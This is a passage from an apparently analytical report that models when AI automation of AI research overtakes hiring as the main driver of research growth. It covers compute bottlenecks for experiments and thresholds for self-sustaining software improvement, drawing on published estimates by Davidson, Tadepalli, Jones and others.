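| 4 | 2.0 times | 18 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 4 points | 24 points |

Quadrupling AI labour from k = 1 makes the laboratory 38% more productive, but AI automation is then no longer the larger driver of growth. Similarly, a kitchen that can already cook 400 meals but has too few waiters to serve them gains little from being able to cook 800, while each additional waiter becomes more valuable.

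If AI takes on no new tasks, k grows at the difference between the two growth rates. With Davidson's rates, k goes from 1 to 4 in just under two years and to 100 in about six. At the laboratories' current rates, it would reach 100 in less than three years. AI that overtakes people at 25% automation could therefore fall behind again within months if its range of tasks stopped growing.

The share s also corresponds to AI's share of a laboratory's spending on researchers and AI, provided the laboratory divides its budget to make the fastest progress. Benjamin Jones (2025) models such a laboratory in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and finds that a 1% improvement in its machines speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of spending. By the same logic, AI overtakes people at current growth rates once it accounts for about 25% of spending on researchers and AI, whatever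 f, k and ρ are.

OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 of AI a day in late August 2026. If a researcher cost the company $1,800 a day, or $450,000 for 250 working days, AI would account for 25% of combined spending on the researcher and AI. The share would be lower if researchers cost more. This is only a rough test, because a laboratory that can't get enough chips spends less on AI than it would like, and s is then higher than AI's share of spending.

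### How much partial automation can raise research input

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy gives 1/(1−f) as a lower bound on the boost from automating a fraction f of the tasks. For example, if AI takes over half the tasks, people can do twice as much work on the other half, and research input doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its half.

Research input reaches its upper bound when AI labour is unlimited. The AI term in the CES function then vanishes, and research input is 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ) times its original level. At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half the tasks can raise research input to at most eight times its original level. A factor of two comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and a factor of four comes from the abundance of AI labour.

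| Tasks that AI does | Lower bound | Upper bound at ρ = −0.5 | Upper bound at ρ = −1 (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 |

f alone is therefore a poor guide to how much faster research goes. A large boost also doesn't mean that AI is driving growth. A laboratory close to its upper bound at 50% automation does nearly eight times as much research as it would without AI, but almost all further growth comes from hiring.

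These are immediate gains at a given level of technology, and they shrink later as ideas get harder to find. They also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do, such as those that need physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would speed up progress in hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the input that corresponds to equipment is computing power for experiments.

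### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

Davidson describes his evidence for ρ as "weakly-relevant". According to Tadepalli, models of this kind put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 (ρ = −0.64), which comes from one of these models, Epoch AI's GATE. None of this evidence measures whether extra code can make up for a shortage of good experimental ideas.

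Bottlenecks may be stronger than Davidson assumes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks in an economy "weak links", because output depends most on whatever is scarcest. An earlier draft sets σ at 0.5, which makes ρ −1, and cites surveys in which the median estimate of σ between machines and workers is about the same. Jones and Tonetti argue that the true value for tasks is probably no higher. When wages rise, firms use more machines on tasks they have already automated and also automate new ones. Estimates that include both responses make tasks look easier to substitute for one another than they are. The same objection applies to Davidson's value if it comes from such estimates.

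Their other evidence is that the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing power became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it, as expected if σ is below 1. They calculate that, for the same reason, unlimited productivity in everything software does now, about 2% of the economy, would raise output by only about 2%.

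The evidence above is about the whole economy, but Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) estimated ρ for research itself, across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. Their estimates come from differences among researchers, so they measure how well strong researchers make up for weak ones. AI could make up for missing people better or worse than that.

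He supports it with an example from his own field. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026) also uses matrix inversion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and points out that people still have to choose the matrix and the hypothesis. Jones concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

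Benjamin Jones's model shows how large that majority would have to be. He assumes that a third of research budgets initially goes to machines and that ρ is −1. If all research machines became infinitely productive, progress would be four times as fast if AI also took over a quarter of what researchers do now, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at them. Each of these results includes a factor of 2.25 from the existing machines becoming infinitely productive. Dividing by that factor gives Davidson's upper bound at ρ = −1.

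The next table gives f* for the three values of ρ, with Davidson's growth rates and f constant (own arithmetic).

| ρ | σ | Who uses it | f* at k = 4 | f* at k = 10 | f* at k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | Davidson | 33% | 44% | 71% |
| −0.64 | 0.61 | Tadepalli | 38% | 52% | 83% |
| −1 | 0.5 | Benjamin Jones; Jones and Tonetti | 50% | 71% | 96% |

A ρ of −1 has slightly better support because at least one of the estimates behind it comes from research. But it is an average across sciences, many of which depend on laboratories and slow physical experiments. Benjamin Jones himself expects highly capable AI to have a much larger effect in fields such as software design, where almost all the work is cognitive.

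### Automating new tasks

Productivity grew in the past despite bottlenecks this strong because firms kept automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. That figure relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

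Their forecasts depend on the pace of automation in the same way. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, accepts much of this reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner.

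Tadepalli applies the argument to AI research, starting from the fact that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, more copies of a weak AI can't do a task that is beyond it, so he distinguishes two kinds of progress. The capability elasticity, μ, is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when AI technology improves by 1%. The efficiency elasticity, η, is the percentage rise, for the same improvement, in research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI already does.

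Tasks that only humans can do limit research, and this limit (Davidson's upper bound) rises as AI becomes more capable. For each 1% improvement in technology, the limit rises by μ/(1−σ) percent and the supply of AI labour rises by η percent. In the long run, research grows only as fast as the slower of the two. If μ/(1−σ) is larger than η, AI's share of growth, s, approaches 100% and the human bottleneck disappears. If it is smaller, s falls towards zero.

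Tadepalli estimates μ from time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do all research tasks shorter than its horizon and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people.

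He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. With software progress alone, the human-only share shrinks at a continuous rate of 116% a year, which raises the human limit by about 300% a year, while AI labour grows by only 92%. So in his central case the human limit rises about three times as fast as the supply of AI labour, and efficiency holds research back. Efficiency is also the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations. He uses these simulations mainly to study when growth sustains itself.

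This result hardly depends on ρ and depends far more on the pace of automation. Tadepalli estimates capability returns, the number of times the human limit doubles when cumulative research input doubles, at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the central estimate would be 1.35 (own arithmetic), so the limit would still rise faster than research input.

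### How fast automation has to be

The crossover sets a lower bar than Tadepalli's simulations, because AI only has to contribute more than hiring does. When f rises by f' a year, the CES function adds a third term to the growth of research input. At ρ = −0.5 this is

f' × 3 × (1 − k^−0.5) / (1 − f + f × k^−0.5)

The next table counts this term as AI's contribution and again uses Davidson's growth rates (own arithmetic).

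| k | f* if f is constant | f* if f rises 5 points a year | f* if f rises 10 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 44% | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 71% | 33% | AI leads from the start |

In the last column, more AI labour lowers the threshold instead of raising it. Abundant AI adds little to the tasks it already does, but a great deal to each new task it takes over. These two effects cancel when f rises by 6.7 points a year, and f* then stays at 20% whatever k is. By Davidson's estimates, human investment alone would raise f more slowly than this, by about 5 points a year, until it reaches 20%. His best guess is that AI would then need five years to become able to automate all software and hardware research tasks, a faster average pace of 16 points a year.

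At the laboratories' current growth rates, f would have to rise much faster to keep bottlenecks from raising the threshold above 25%. It would have to rise by about 22 percentage points a year, or by 32 with ρ = −1. Staff and computing power are now growing so quickly that new tasks have to contribute more to make a difference.

Tadepalli's estimates easily meet this requirement. Because laboratories also buy more computing power, the full growth in time horizons applies, and the human-only share would shrink by 92% a year. A laboratory that had automated 25% of its research would reach 94% a year later. At 25% automation, the required rise of 22 points a year takes only about a ninth of that rate of shrinkage, so AI would keep its lead even if his estimate were far too high. At Davidson's 16 points a year, AI would not keep its lead.

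The estimate is probably too high. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so the tasks may not represent how researchers spend their time. Very long projects are especially hard to time, and leaving them out makes research look easier to automate. Using other data, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of the horizon could automate as little as 30% of the remaining work, which would still be enough. A more serious problem is that tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Choosing between two research directions may take an hour and still be beyond an AI that can do days of software work.

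People also take on new tasks as machines take over old ones. Benjamin Jones cites a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, while people's share of the important research tasks remained high. Jones expects researchers to add the task of checking AI's work where mistakes have serious consequences. Tadepalli's model has a fixed list of tasks, so it can't represent new ones.

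The model also assumes that the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero, so it excludes tasks that AI will never do. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5% of tasks stay human forever. If the same were true of research, people would eventually regain the lead, but it could take a long time. With 95% automation, Davidson's growth rates and ρ = −0.5, AI would stay ahead until k reached about 5,800, which takes more than eleven years from k = 1. With ρ = −1, AI would lose the lead at k = 76, after about six years.

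## Computing power for experiments as a separate input

An AI that could do every research task would still need chips to test its ideas. Testing an idea for a better training algorithm usually requires training models with and without it, and extra researchers, human or AI, don't supply the computing power for that. Davidson's 2023 formula leaves this input out of software research. Tadepalli also leaves it out, and warns that his model does not describe what happens when a shortage of experiments holds research back.

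Adding computing power for experiments as a separate input can change the answer a great deal. With Davidson's growth rates, if its growth counts as human investment, f* is 54% when experiments have a weight of 0.3 in research and 100% when the weight is 0.5.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI calculated this split from press reports of OpenAI's total spending on computing power and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

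Companies that can copy others' ideas still need to run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

The computing power available for experiments grows mainly because companies buy more of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Better chips add to the growth, but the engineers who design them mostly work for other companies. AI contributes indirectly, through the revenue that pays for some of the chips and through software that reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

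Running AI researchers also takes chips that could otherwise run experiments. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start, when nearly all of OpenAI's research computing power was still going to experiments and training.

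### Adding experiments to the formula

Let X be the computing power used for experiments and b its weight in research. The basic formula becomes

I = X^b × (L^(1−f) × C^f)^(1−b)

and research input grows at

g(I) = b × g(X) + (1−b) × [(1−f) × g(L) + f × g(C)]

Suppose staff grows by 25% a year and effective compute by 100%, as Davidson assumes, and computing power for experiments (X) also grows by 100%. With b = 0.3 and AI doing 20% of the tasks, AI and hiring each add 14 percentage points to the yearly growth of research input. Experiments add 30, more than AI and hiring combined. AI therefore matches hiring but not human investment as a whole, which also includes buying the chips for experiments.

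If all growth in X counts as human investment, AI's contribution equals the human one when

f* = [g(L) + b/(1−b) × g(X)] / [g(L) + g(C)]

This gives f* = 20% at b = 0, 54% at b = 0.3 and 100% at b = 0.5. Above 0.5, human investment stays ahead even if AI does all the research. Whenever X and C grow at the same rate, f* is exactly 100% at b = 0.5, however fast staff numbers grow, so the limit does not depend on Davidson's numbers.

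The factor 1−b multiplies both AI and hiring, so AI still overtakes hiring alone at 20%, however important experiments are. As in the basic calculation, the lower threshold applies if people run short, and the higher one applies if money runs short.

### How large the weight is

The share of the research budget that goes to experiments gives an estimate of b, just as spending gives an estimate of AI's share of growth. Ho and Whitfill used this rule in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, and guessed that computing power takes between 59% and 75% of research spending at the leading laboratories, with a central value of 67%.

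Anthropic also seems to spend more on computing power for research than on researchers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Computing power for research and development accounted for $4.1 billion and running models for customers for $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all salaries. Even if all of that had paid for researchers, computing power would have made up 59% of research spending. Excluding a tenth of the research computing budget for final training runs, the share they took at OpenAI in 2024, lowers the figure to 56% (own arithmetic).

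So b is probably above a half, which would rule out the crossover if all growth in X is human investment. The spending rule is approximate, though, since chips are scarce and laboratories may misjudge what helps most. The figures also predate the rapid growth in AI coding. Some of the computing power listed in accounts as research now runs AI researchers, so it belongs in C rather than X.

### Credit for cheaper experiments

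Eth and Davidson point out that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for training runs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Once AI does part of the research behind these gains, it is responsible for some of the growth in X.

In Davidson's forecast, software contributes 31 of the 100 percentage points of growth in effective compute. The next table uses the same split for X and shows f* under three ways of dividing the credit (own arithmetic).

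| Weight of experiments, b | All growth in X is human | AI gets credit for half the software gains | AI gets credit for all the software gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.67 | never | never | 81% |

It is natural to credit AI with half the growth in software efficiency at the crossover, because AI then supplies half the growth in research input and so, after a while, half the growth in efficiency. These two shares cancel out, so f* is the same as if software had not reduced the compute that experiments need. In practice AI's share of efficiency growth would be smaller at first, because efficiency lags behind research. The laboratories' current growth rates give similar results. With b = 0.5, f* is 100%, 74% or 47%, depending on how much of the efficiency growth is credited to AI.

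The credit disappears if only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion. A laboratory that uses the gains to build a more capable model also needs more capable test models. It can therefore run more of these near-frontier experiments only if its computing power for research grows faster than its computing power for training.

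If the computing power available for experiments grows as fast as the computing power each near-frontier experiment needs, the number of these experiments stays constant. Human investment then adds nothing to that number, and f* returns to 20% for any b. But with b = 0.5, research input at the crossover grows by only 20% a year, instead of the 40% it would if experiments didn't matter.

### Evidence from the laboratories

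A fixed weight b assumes that research labour can replace experiments moderately well. As AI labour becomes plentiful, experiments matter less if labour can easily replace them. If labour is a poor replacement, they matter more and more, as human-only tasks do in the CES model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power and researchers can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on computing power having become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more a company responds by increasing computing power per employee, the better one input must be at replacing the other. They measure this response as σ, the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise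 by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

The basic version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers of 2.58, which means each can easily replace the other. The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would contribute nothing.

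The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If its price was falling, they were substituting it for labor as it got cheaper, whereas if its price was rising, they were paying more for an input that labor couldn't replace.

The crossover depends on the value of σ. Suppose b, the weight of experiments, starts at 0.5 and research labour grows tenfold relative to experiment compute. If σ is 2.58, b falls to about 0.2 and f* falls to 40%, even if all growth in X is human. If σ is zero, b rises to 1 and AI researchers contribute nothing to growth, however many tasks they do (own arithmetic).

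Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter only if the true fraction varied, and nobody knows whether it did. The assumption especially weakens the second version, as they acknowledge, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also means the second regression uses training computing power to explain a quantity calculated from training computing power, so its nearly perfect fit is weak evidence.

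The first version's estimate is sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line at 1, though they describe the outcome as qualitatively similar. In the second version, σ stays near or below zero in all their checks, but every check uses the same kind of constructed data.

No later estimate has settled the question. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the findings inconclusive and listed no other findings, and Chan and colleagues called the evidence on computing power "mixed".

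### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Davidson considers the objection at length in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). The objection applies estimates of ρ from the wider economy to research labour and computing power. For example, a σ of 0.7 in American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that ρ, if the two inputs are equally important today, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most six times as fast.

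One of his replies is that researchers may not need large experiments. They can often test an idea on small models and extrapolate, and better software lets them run more of these tests. This is partly right. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. For example, a single small test would have undervalued the transformer, but tests at several sizes would have shown its advantage over the LSTM growing.

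Smaller experiments add to growth only if they keep getting smaller. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest one, it can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain. If AI instead finds ways to halve the necessary size every year, this adds 69 percentage points to the growth of useful experiments, all due to AI. With b = 0.5 and the original 100 points of growth in X counted as human, f* falls from 100% to 45% (own arithmetic).

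Davidson also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to. If those experiments were essential, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew at the same time and may have compensated. The leading companies also own a rising share of the chips, so their own experiments may not have become scarcer.

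Davidson also expects abundant AI labour to improve the choice of experiments. AI could develop more promising ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, though the sample was very small. There is now some direct evidence that AI can make good research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

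Better choices make each experiment more valuable, so this seems the most convincing of his replies for the early stages of automation. It is unclear how far the gains go, since better selection can add little once a laboratory wastes few of its experiments.

Davidson's argument from speed limits is less convincing. He says that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But these caps assume that experiments have a weight of 0.5. They are much lower with a weight of two thirds, which Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest.

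| ρ | Fastest possible progress, b = 0.5 | Fastest possible progress, b = 0.67 (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 8 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

A ρ of −0.2 passes Davidson's test in the middle column but fails it in the last. One could respond by moving ρ closer to zero or by accepting a lower speed limit on progress. The argument gives no basis for choosing between these responses, because it starts from an intuition about the speed limit. Davidson himself says that a sceptic could reasonably accept a low limit.

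Davidson has other reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And firms find better ways to use a plentiful input when they have time, which he thinks AI could do within days or weeks. The first reason makes the estimates uncertain in both directions, since the bottleneck could also be worse than the formula predicts. On the last, Davidson may be too optimistic about the time needed, because a laboratory that reorganises its research also has to test the new methods.

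Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware. With his preferred range for ρ, the bottleneck hardly matters until research labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. Even so, the lower limit of that range, ρ = −0.2, has a noticeable effect on the crossover, because the weight of experiments rises from 0.5 to 0.61 if labour grows tenfold relative to experiment compute.

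### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments, arguing that more theory and more statistical analysis of poor data will not resolve this dispute. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. Testing a method at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

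Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as computing power, and suggest using AI labour instead of people to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

The answers would give an estimate of b. Suppose AI still does little of the research, and managers expect 20% more progress from doubling researchers and 40% more from doubling computing power. The weight of experiments is then about 0.65. If the two inputs substitute for each other as the formula with b assumes, doubling both should yield 68% more progress (own arithmetic). An answer above 68% would mean that each input is worth more when the other is plentiful, so a shortage of experiments would be a serious bottleneck, whereas a lower answer would mean that the inputs can replace each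 other more easily.

Managers may be wrong, and their answers about a doubling are weak evidence about a world with a thousand times as much AI labour. The second problem is serious for forecasts of an intelligence explosion but matters less for the crossover, which depends on the weights when AI takes the lead. Laboratories could already help narrow the estimate of b by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such reports.

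## Two further thresholds: doubled research input and self-sustaining growth

The crossover, when AI overtakes hiring as the main source of growth in research, is easy to confuse with two more dramatic thresholds. At one, AI doubles the total amount of research. At the other, AI improves software so fast that progress keeps accelerating without further growth in human investment. At the crossover, a laboratory may be doing only a quarter more research than it would without AI, and its progress would still fade if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips.

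### Doubling research input

AI doubles research input when people and AI together do twice as much research as the same people would do alone. The share of tasks that must be automated for this, f, depends on k, the ratio of the work done on each automated task to the work done on each human task. If k is 1, AI multiplies research input by 1/(1−f), so input doubles when AI does 50% of the tasks. If AI labour is unlimited and ρ is −0.5, the multiplier is 1/(1−f)^3, so input doubles when AI does 21% of the tasks.

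Stronger bottlenecks raise the lower end of this range, to 24% with Tadepalli's ρ of −0.64 and 29% with ρ = −1. The upper end stays at 50% because, when every task gets the same amount of work, it makes no difference how well one task can substitute for another.

The next table compares the doubling threshold with the crossover fraction f*, for ρ = −0.5 and constant f (own arithmetic).

| k | AI doubles research input at | f* at Davidson's growth rates | f* at the laboratories' current rates |
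| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% | 51% |
| 100 | 22% | 71% | 77% |

With more AI labour (a higher k), the doubling comes at a lower level of automation and the crossover at a higher one. The doubling depends on how much AI adds to research now, while the crossover depends on how much it adds to next year's growth. At 40% automation and k = 1, a laboratory does 1.7 times as much research as it would without AI. With Davidson's growth rates, AI adds 40 percentage points to yearly growth and hiring adds 15. If k is 100 instead, the laboratory does 4.1 times as much research, but AI adds 6 points to growth and hiring adds 23. The two thresholds coincide at 32% automation when k is about 3.4.

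Laboratories may have enough chips to make k very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's AI systems could replace 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) the company can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models write on research tasks of up to eight hours. If OpenAI used 1% of this capacity for research and had 5,000 researchers, k would be above 100 and the doubling threshold would be about 22%. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's models. If the tasks AI has only just learned to do take far more computation, k will be lower.

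With a parallelisation penalty λ of 0.7, doubling research input raises the pace of progress by a factor of only 1.6. To double the pace, AI would have to multiply research input by 2.7, which takes between 28% and 63% automation. A shortage of computing power for experiments would raise both figures.

### When software improves its own researchers

If a laboratory makes its software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which then improve the software further. Efficiency growth is self-sustaining if this loop can keep accelerating it after human investment stops growing.

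To find the threshold, we split the growth of effective compute into the growth of software efficiency and the growth of physical compute, which comes from buying more chips and better ones. From here on, r includes the parallelisation penalty, as it does in most published estimates. The research law then becomes

g(software) = r × [(1−f) × g(L) + f × (g(software) + g(physical compute))]

Software growth appears on both sides because software is both the product of the research and one of its inputs. Solving for it gives

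g(software) = r × [(1−f) × g(L) + f × g(physical compute)] / (1 − r × f)

Suppose r is 1.25, staff grows by 25% a year, and physical compute grows by 50% a year. If people do all the research, software efficiency grows by 31% a year. If AI does 25% of the tasks, the numerator is 39% and the denominator is 0.69, so software efficiency grows by 57% a year.

Hiring and chips directly produce the 39% growth. That growth increases the supply of AI researchers, which adds another 0.31 × 39%, or 12%, to software growth. That 12% adds 4%, the 4% adds about 1%, and so on. Because each addition is less than a third of the one before, the total settles at 57% instead of increasing without limit.

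If r × f is 1 or more, the additions no longer shrink and growth has no steady rate to settle at. The threshold for self-sustaining growth is therefore f = 1/r, which is 80% if r is 1.25 and 40% if r is 2.5. Growth at a laboratory that passed this threshold would keep rising from its current rate, rather than become infinite at once, because efficiency lags behind research.

Growth is self-sustaining if it would continue after the company stopped hiring and buying chips. With r = 1.25 and f = 25%, a 10% gain in software increases research input by 2.5%, which eventually yields only 3% more software, so progress fades. With r = 2.5 and f = 40%, the same gain increases research input by 4%, which yields another 10% gain in software, just enough to keep growth going.

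The following table shows long-run growth in the first example as AI takes over more tasks (own arithmetic).

| AI does | Software growth per year | Hiring adds to research growth | AI adds to research growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 31% | 25 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 40% | 88% | 15 points | 55 points |
| 60% | 200% | 10 points | 150 points |
| 75% | 875% | 6 points | 694 points |
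| 80% | no steady rate | 5 points | no limit |

At 60% automation, software efficiency would grow more than sevenfold every year. This growth would still slow down if the company stopped investing, though to an outsider it might look like an explosion. Growth can also speed up for years at a laboratory whose automated fraction is rising but still far below 80%.

### Why the crossover comes first

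In this example, AI contributes as much to growth as hiring does at 20% automation, and growth becomes self-sustaining at 80%. The order is the same for other numbers. As f approaches 1/r, AI's contribution rises without limit, while hiring can never add more than g(L), so AI must overtake hiring at some lower value of f.

The gap between the thresholds depends on r. If r is 4, the crossover comes at 10% and self-sustaining growth at 25%. If r is 0.8, the crossover comes at 24%, but growth never sustains itself, even if AI does all the research. With the laboratories' current growth rates and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r, the thresholds are 21% and 93%. AI can therefore be the main driver of efficiency growth long before that growth could sustain itself, and reaching the crossover is no evidence that it ever will.

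If all growth in chip spending counts as human investment, f* also depends on the feedback from software. At current rates, f* is 99% if software keeps improving by 92% a year however much AI contributes, but only about 40% once software has had time to respond fully to faster research.

With bottlenecks, the threshold for self-sustaining growth applies to AI's share of growth, s, instead of f. This share falls as AI labour becomes abundant, so a laboratory can pass the threshold and later drop below it. Suppose r is 2.5 and AI automates 60% of the tasks but never more. At first s is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.4. With ρ = −0.5, s falls to 0.4 once automated tasks get five times as much work as human ones, and growth slows from then on.

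Acceleration lasts only if AI keeps taking over tasks, so Tadepalli's model requires two conditions to hold. The efficiency returns must exceed 1, meaning the supply of AI labour more than doubles whenever cumulative research input doubles. The capability returns, which measure how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises, must also exceed 1. The first condition is the same as r × f > 1 when f is close to 100%, and f approaches 100% in his model.

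Tadepalli's central estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns easily meets the capability condition. His estimate for the efficiency returns is only 1.07, and lowering it by about 6% would rule out an explosion. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a time when people did most of the research.

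The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Almost none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Published estimates of r

The most direct way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson do this for several fields of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of researchers. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would make r greater than 1. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled every 15 months, a growth rate of about 55% a year, while Davidson's count of computer vision authors grew by 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives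 an r of about 2.8 (own arithmetic), though the two figures may not cover the same years.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adjusts this kind of evidence for the case where AI has taken over all research while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Only labour grows in that case, so the paper multiplies the returns by the weight of labour in research. If labour has a weight of one half, returns of 2.4 to all inputs become an r of 1.2. The paper also allows for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. Its median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Davidson and Houlden think it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

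The next table includes these estimates, two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one from computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), all as Tadepalli lists them. The thresholds are this report's own arithmetic.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range of r | Threshold at central r | Threshold at highest r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 93% | 40% |
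| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 83% | 28% |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 | none given | 25% |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 53% | 31% |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 79% | 48% |
| Erdil and co-authors | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | never | 89% |

All the central estimates of the threshold are above 50%. Four of the six ranges include values of r below 1, for which growth never becomes self-sustaining.

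Chan and colleagues list several reasons why r could be higher than these studies suggest. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and better tools for AI agents. A more capable model may also be worth more than a larger number of weak ones.

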